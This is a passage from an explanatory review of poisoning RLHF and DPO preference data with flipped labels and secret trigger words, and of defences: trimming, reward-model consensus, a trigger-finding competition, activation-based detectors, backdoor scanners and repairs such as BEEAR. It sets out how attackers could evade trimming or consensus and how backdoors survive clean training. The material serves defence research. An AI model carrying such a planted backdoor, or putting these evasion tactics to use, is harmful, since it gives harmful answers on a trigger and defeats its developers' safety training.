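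The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose K is 30% of the data and the largest shifts, including s*, all have length 1. Without a defence, the flips could move the average gradient by at most 0.3. With Trim-K, the limit is 1.03, because the paper's general formula allows B to be as large as 0.6 and the surviving flips can add at most 0.43. The true value of B may be much smaller than 0.6, but the general limit always exceeds the one for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't rank one method above another.

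### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, the team used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped the labels on 30% of them (48,000), which they call a severe stress test. The policy was log-linear and used 384 features per answer, taken from a small language model that stayed unchanged. It chose among 100 prepared answers to each prompt rather than writing its own. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better.

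| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest s | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
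| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-corrected DPO behaved as the two-topic example would suggest. It was the best method against random flips, but under the targeted attack it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO, even with the true flip rate.

The middle column makes Trim-K look more effective than it is, because the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the largest s and Trim-K deleted exactly those pairs. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes entirely from losing 30% of the data.

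The targeted attack is a harder test. It uses BMP-A, the greedy method from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper, to reverse what DPO had learned. Trim-K deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with a quarter of the unflipped ones. About 27,800 of the 112,000 remaining labels were still false, so the poisoning rate fell only from 30% to 25%. The result was slightly worse than with no defence.

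The penalty cut ordinary DPO's distance to the clean policy from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118. WDPO, a 2025 method designed for changes in the population of users, did better than either at 0.103. Attacks barely affect it, but its distance is still 0.096 on clean labels, so it gets little closer to the clean policy even when there is no attack.

None of these attackers adapted to the defence. The guarantee covers attackers who do, but the researchers didn't test how much damage they could cause. An attacker who knew K could calculate s for every pair and flip only labels just below the cut-off. Every flip would survive, and the developer would discard only honest labels.

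### The price on clean data

With K set to zero, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K are the same as ordinary DPO, so they give no protection against flipped labels. A developer who can't rule out flipped labels needs a higher K, which can change the policy even when the data is clean. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K ended 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K ended 0.007 from it. The penalty moved the policy further, to a distance of 0.069, even without trimming.

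These drawbacks matter most at realistic poisoning rates. A second set of experiments used samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets and ran the targeted attack at several rates. The distances are on a different scale because the policy chose between only two answers.

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO, 5% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | Ordinary DPO, 20% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
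| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

With 20% of the data poisoned, the defended policy was closer to the clean one than undefended DPO was on all three datasets, but at 5% it was about twice as far away. Most attacks on preference data in the literature poison 5% or less, so in that range this defence would usually do more damage than the attack, at least by this measure.

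The measure averages over ordinary prompts, so a backdoor that changed the answers only when a rare word appeared would hardly affect it. Neither set of experiments included a trigger.

Choosing K is also difficult. The researchers fixed the attack at 20% and used the clean policy to find the best K for each method. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best value was zero in eight of nine runs, which means no trimming. With the penalty, they usually did best by deleting 32%, more than the 20% the attacker had flipped. Judging by these results, the best K isn't a reliable estimate of the number of false labels, and a real developer has no clean policy to compare with.

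The team also replaced the log-linear policy with a small neural network with only eight hidden units. At a 30% flip rate, the distance was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. These results are encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover such networks. In a full language model, the developer would also have to decide which features to use when measuring s. Trimming may be particularly harmful to safety training. A refusal is very different from a set of dangerous instructions, so the pairs that most clearly teach a model to refuse could be among the first removed.

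### Groups of reward models

A developer who trains a separate reward model can train several and combine their scores. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a framework for coping with unstable and imperfect reward models. Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out that this and similar work addresses noise that nobody designed to mislead the algorithm. In *A framework for mitigating malicious RLHF feedback in LLM training using consensus based reward*, Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025) propose COBRA, which bases the reward on a consensus to counter deliberate corruption.

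The protection a consensus of reward models gives depends on how the poisoned labels are spread among them. Suppose a project has 40 contractors, and two dishonest ones together supply 5% of the labels. The developer divides the contractors into five groups of eight, trains one reward model on each group's labels, puts the scores on a common scale and uses the median. The two attackers can corrupt at most two of the five models, so the median always lies within the range of the three honest models' scores. A secret word that reverses the ranking in two models would not reverse the median as long as the other three agree.

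If the developer shuffles the pairs before dividing them, all five reward models receive about 5% poison and can all learn the trigger, making the vote unanimous but wrong. The same can happen if the developer trains five copies on the full dataset with different random seeds. The models are independent only if their data is, so the developer needs provenance records to divide the pairs by contributor. Even without an attack, dividing the data has the drawback that each model learns from only a fifth of the labels. An attacker who knew about the division would try to get accomplices into three of the five groups, which is harder than corrupting the same number of labels in one place.

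Mandal et al. (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, extend the same caution from a few reward models to a whole set. Their method first finds a confidence set of reward functions that remain plausible given that some of the data may be corrupt. It then looks for a pessimistic policy, which does well even under the least favourable function in the set. They describe this as the first provable protection against corruption for RLHF on a fixed dataset.

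The guarantees of robust losses and cautious policies depend on how well the data covers the situations the policy will meet. A secret trigger word creates a gap in that coverage, because almost every pair that contains it may come from the attacker, and neither method can recover honest preferences that nobody recorded. Against triggers, a developer would probably gain more from having a second annotator label every pair, or from using separate data sources for fine-tuning and preferences, because both can limit the attacker's control before training begins.

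## Can a poisoned model be detected and repaired after training?

A developer who learns of an attack only after training, or who downloads a model that somebody else trained, has to examine the model itself. Standard accuracy tests are little help, because a backdoored reward model can rank pairs without the trigger as accurately as a clean model does. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

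A developer might want to detect that a model is poisoned, find the trigger, or remove the planted behaviour. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A developer may detect poisoning without learning anything about the trigger, and some repair methods work without first detecting the poisoning or knowing the trigger.

### A competition to find planted triggers

A 2024 conference on trustworthy machine learning hosted a competition to find triggers that five models had learned through RLHF. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) poisoned 25% of each model's preference data to make the backdoors strong. That is five times the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack had reached the language model.

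Entrants received the five models (all Llama 2 7B), 42,500 preference examples and a clean reward model. For each of the five models, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens. The organisers added each string to all 2,300 questions in a private test set and averaged the reward model's scores for the answers. They then summed each entry's five averages, with a lower total meaning more harmful answers.

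| Strings added to the questions | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |

The bottom five of the 12 valid entries achieved less than a quarter of the planted triggers' effect.

The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. But a string can work well without resembling the trigger. On one model, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, although the two shared no tokens. Optimised strings can also make clean models misbehave, so searching for triggers this way could raise false alarms. The competition provided no way to measure how often, because all five models were poisoned.

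The two leading teams narrowed the search for triggers by comparing how the five models stored tokens. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in poisoned data, so their numbers should change more than most. All five models came from the same base model, so the teams could look for tokens whose numbers had changed in one model but not in the others. The winning team cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models, and to 480 for the other. Even 62 tokens can form more than 900 million five-token strings, so the team swapped tokens at random, one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the score.

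Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with a single suspect model has no similarly trained models to compare it with. The third-placed team did not use such comparisons, but its string had little effect on one of the models. Entrants also had a hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which helped the runner-up guess missing words.

### Catching a reversed preference inside a reward model

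*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for a trigger's effects in a reward model's internal activity. It calls a preference unstable if a change that preserves the meaning makes the model reverse its ranking of two answers. The researchers caused such reversals by paraphrasing the answers, by adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, and by putting a secret trigger word in the prompt. They tested the trigger on a 7B reward model from Rando and Tramèr's study, trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the rankings that this model had got right on Anthropic's test data.

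The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that *SAFER* used to clean preference data, to break the activity of one middle layer into 16,384 features. They averaged each feature over the tokens of an answer, which gives a list z for each answer. A small classifier then read the differences,

d = |z(A) − z(B)|,

and estimated the probability that something had reversed the ranking. It learned from 70% of the pairs and was right on 92.7% of the rest. The same classifier managed only 54.3% when it read the layer's raw activity, barely better than guessing. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

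The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. If half of the test pairs were ordinary, an error rate of 7.3% could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 14.6%. If only one pair in 10,000 contained a trigger, even a 7% false-alarm rate would produce about 700 false alarms for every pair with a trigger. The developer could require stronger evidence before flagging a pair, but might then miss some triggers.

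The researchers also tried two repairs, which change the scores but not the reward model's weights. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most when the trigger is present. Residual correction learns to use all the features to calculate an adjustment to each score. It is trained to restore the right ranking on altered pairs, with a penalty for any adjustment on ordinary ones. The table gives the results on Anthropic's data and on RewardBench 2, which tests general ability.

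| Repair | Correct with trigger | Correct without trigger | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 41.8% |
| Feature steering | 95.1% | 95.6% | 41.3% |
| Residual correction | 21.3% | 97.7% | 41.5% |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 14.1% | 95.8% | – |

The first row is exactly 0% and 100% because the researchers kept only pairs that the trigger had reversed. Feature steering restored the correct order in almost all of them but made 4.4% of the ordinary rankings incorrect. The half-point loss on RewardBench 2 is small, but this reward model had little general ability to begin with, whereas one of the clean models in the study scored 87.0%.

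Residual correction failed on this dataset, yet it restored 91.5% of the reversed rankings on TruthfulQA. Good detection therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in 1B and 8B language models with a trigger that makes them switch to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. (Those backdoors did not come from preference data.)

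The main limitation of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is that its backdoor test assumes the defender already knows the trigger, a secret word. The researchers put this word into prompts to train the classifier and choose the features, then tested both with the same word. A developer who knew the word could delete it from every prompt. The paper tested unfamiliar versions of the other two changes, on a clean reward model, but did not test a new trigger. Detection accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for new warnings and endorsements, and from 94.6% to 72.5% for paraphrases by a different language model. Correcting the reward model would also not repair a language model that had already learned from its corrupt scores.

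### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs of a backdoor in a language model:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- The model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and will repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with formatting markers alone.
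- Partial or corrupted versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. The third sign makes the search easier because a string that closely resembles the trigger can still activate the backdoor. The developer doesn't need to train the model further but must have its weights.

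According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on all 13.

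These results may not carry over to preference poisoning. Microsoft planted its test backdoors by fine-tuning and reports no test on a model trained with RLHF. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, whereas Rando and Tramèr's secret word unlocks a different harmful answer to each request. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. PPO might also leave less text to recover, since it trains a model on its own answers rather than the attacker's. Dutta and colleagues used anger as a trigger, which can be worded in many ways, so there is no single string to find.

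*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 7B model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt opens with a marker about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the behaviour, but a human investigator could use them to continue the search for the trigger. This backdoor also did not come from preference labels.

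### Does more clean training remove a backdoor?

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean data. The earlier reward model with two adjustable numbers suggests why this often fails. The bonus for a safe answer was w = 2.20, and the secret word changed it by v = −3.58. Clean pairs without the secret word leave v unchanged, so they would have to raise w above 3.58 before the safe answer won on triggered requests. This would require the clean labels to favour the safe answer more than 97% of the time.

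Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried clean DPO on the five competition models, training each on about 16,000 pairs' worth of Anthropic's preference data. With the trigger present, the average score from the clean reward model rose by four to six points on three models and barely changed on a fourth. On the fifth, the backdoor became stronger. The paper's phrase "little or no improvement" understates the gains on three models, but triggered answers still had negative average scores on all five.

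Clean DPO worked better on two of the five models when the training prompts included strings that the third-placed team had found in the competition. The triggered score improved by a further 4.5 points on one and 1.9 on the other. It hardly changed on the remaining three, although the team's strings had produced harmful answers on two of them, so training with a string that triggers the behaviour does not always remove it.

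*AdvBDGen* (2024) also found that backdoors planted through preference data survived several rounds of safety training on Anthropic's data. A trigger whose wording varied from prompt to prompt was harder to remove than a fixed one, even when the defender had found a very large number of examples.

Further training with DPO or reinforcement learning has had mixed results against backdoors planted during supervised fine-tuning. Clean DPO almost eliminated a backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted in a 1.7B model. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on mathematical reasoning weakened a backdoor in a 3B model, but the attack still succeeded more than half of the time and the model's benchmark scores fell. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor that made coding agents worse at ordinary tasks, then trained them further with clean reinforcement learning. Their ordinary performance recovered,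 which removed a symptom that might have warned the developer, but the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% on a 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% on a 9B one.

### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

If clean prompts don't activate the backdoor, the developer can try to activate it from inside the model. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that a trigger shifts a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the request. Their method looks for a single shift δ that has a similar effect on many harmful requests. It chooses the δ that minimises the average of

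loss(start of a compliant answer) − loss(refusal),

so that the model becomes likely to comply and unlikely to refuse. Next, the method holds δ fixed and trains the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness. It then searches for a new δ and repeats the process. The defender needs examples of harmful requests and refusals, but not of the attacker's trigger or text.

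Zeng and colleagues tested this on two of the competition models, using 120 harmful requests that they had kept out of the repair.

| | First model, before | First model, after | Fifth model, before | Fifth model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with trigger, judged by GPT-4 | 95.0% | 0.8% | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Answers with trigger that don't refuse, by keyword | 99.2% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.5% |
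| Usefulness on MT-Bench, out of 10 | 2.96 | 4.10 | 3.92 | 4.17 |

The repair almost eliminated the harmful answers, leaving about one in 120. The gain in usefulness is less impressive, because the competition models had learned mainly to be harmless and were poor assistants before the repair, so training on ordinary conversations may have improved them regardless of the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues also warn that MT-Bench mostly measures style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability. On five 7B models with backdoors from supervised fine-tuning, the method cut harmful answers from 76–83% to 0–7.5%.

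Sheshadri and colleagues used a related method, latent adversarial training, on all five competition models. It finds a separate disturbance for each prompt, rather than one shared shift, at four layers of the model. Each disturbance minimises the DPO loss for a flipped label, so it pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The model then has to learn to prefer the harmless answer despite the disturbance. The table covers four of the models and gives the clean reward model's average score for their answers to triggered prompts, where higher is safer.

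| Competition model | Before | Clean DPO | DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| Third | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Fifth | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

The method was far more effective than clean DPO, but it only partly repaired the fourth model, which scored 3.9 without the trigger. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, were less than one percentage point lower than after clean DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the method is difficult to tune and that none of their models had more than 10 billion parameters.

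Both repairs require the defender to have a rough idea of what the attacker wanted. Zeng and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests may not remove a backdoor that makes it recommend a particular web address. The same presumably applies to a backdoor that makes it recommend smoked paprika. Zeng and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to survive the repair.

Zeng and colleagues suggest using their method on every model before release, even if no one suspects a backdoor. This would avoid the need for detection, but all eight models in their main tests were backdoored, so the results don't show whether the repair would degrade a clean one. A developer would also struggle to tell whether the repair had worked, because measuring the remaining harmful answers requires knowing the trigger, as the researchers did. The method instead stops when the usefulness score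 levels off, which doesn't measure whether the backdoor has gone.
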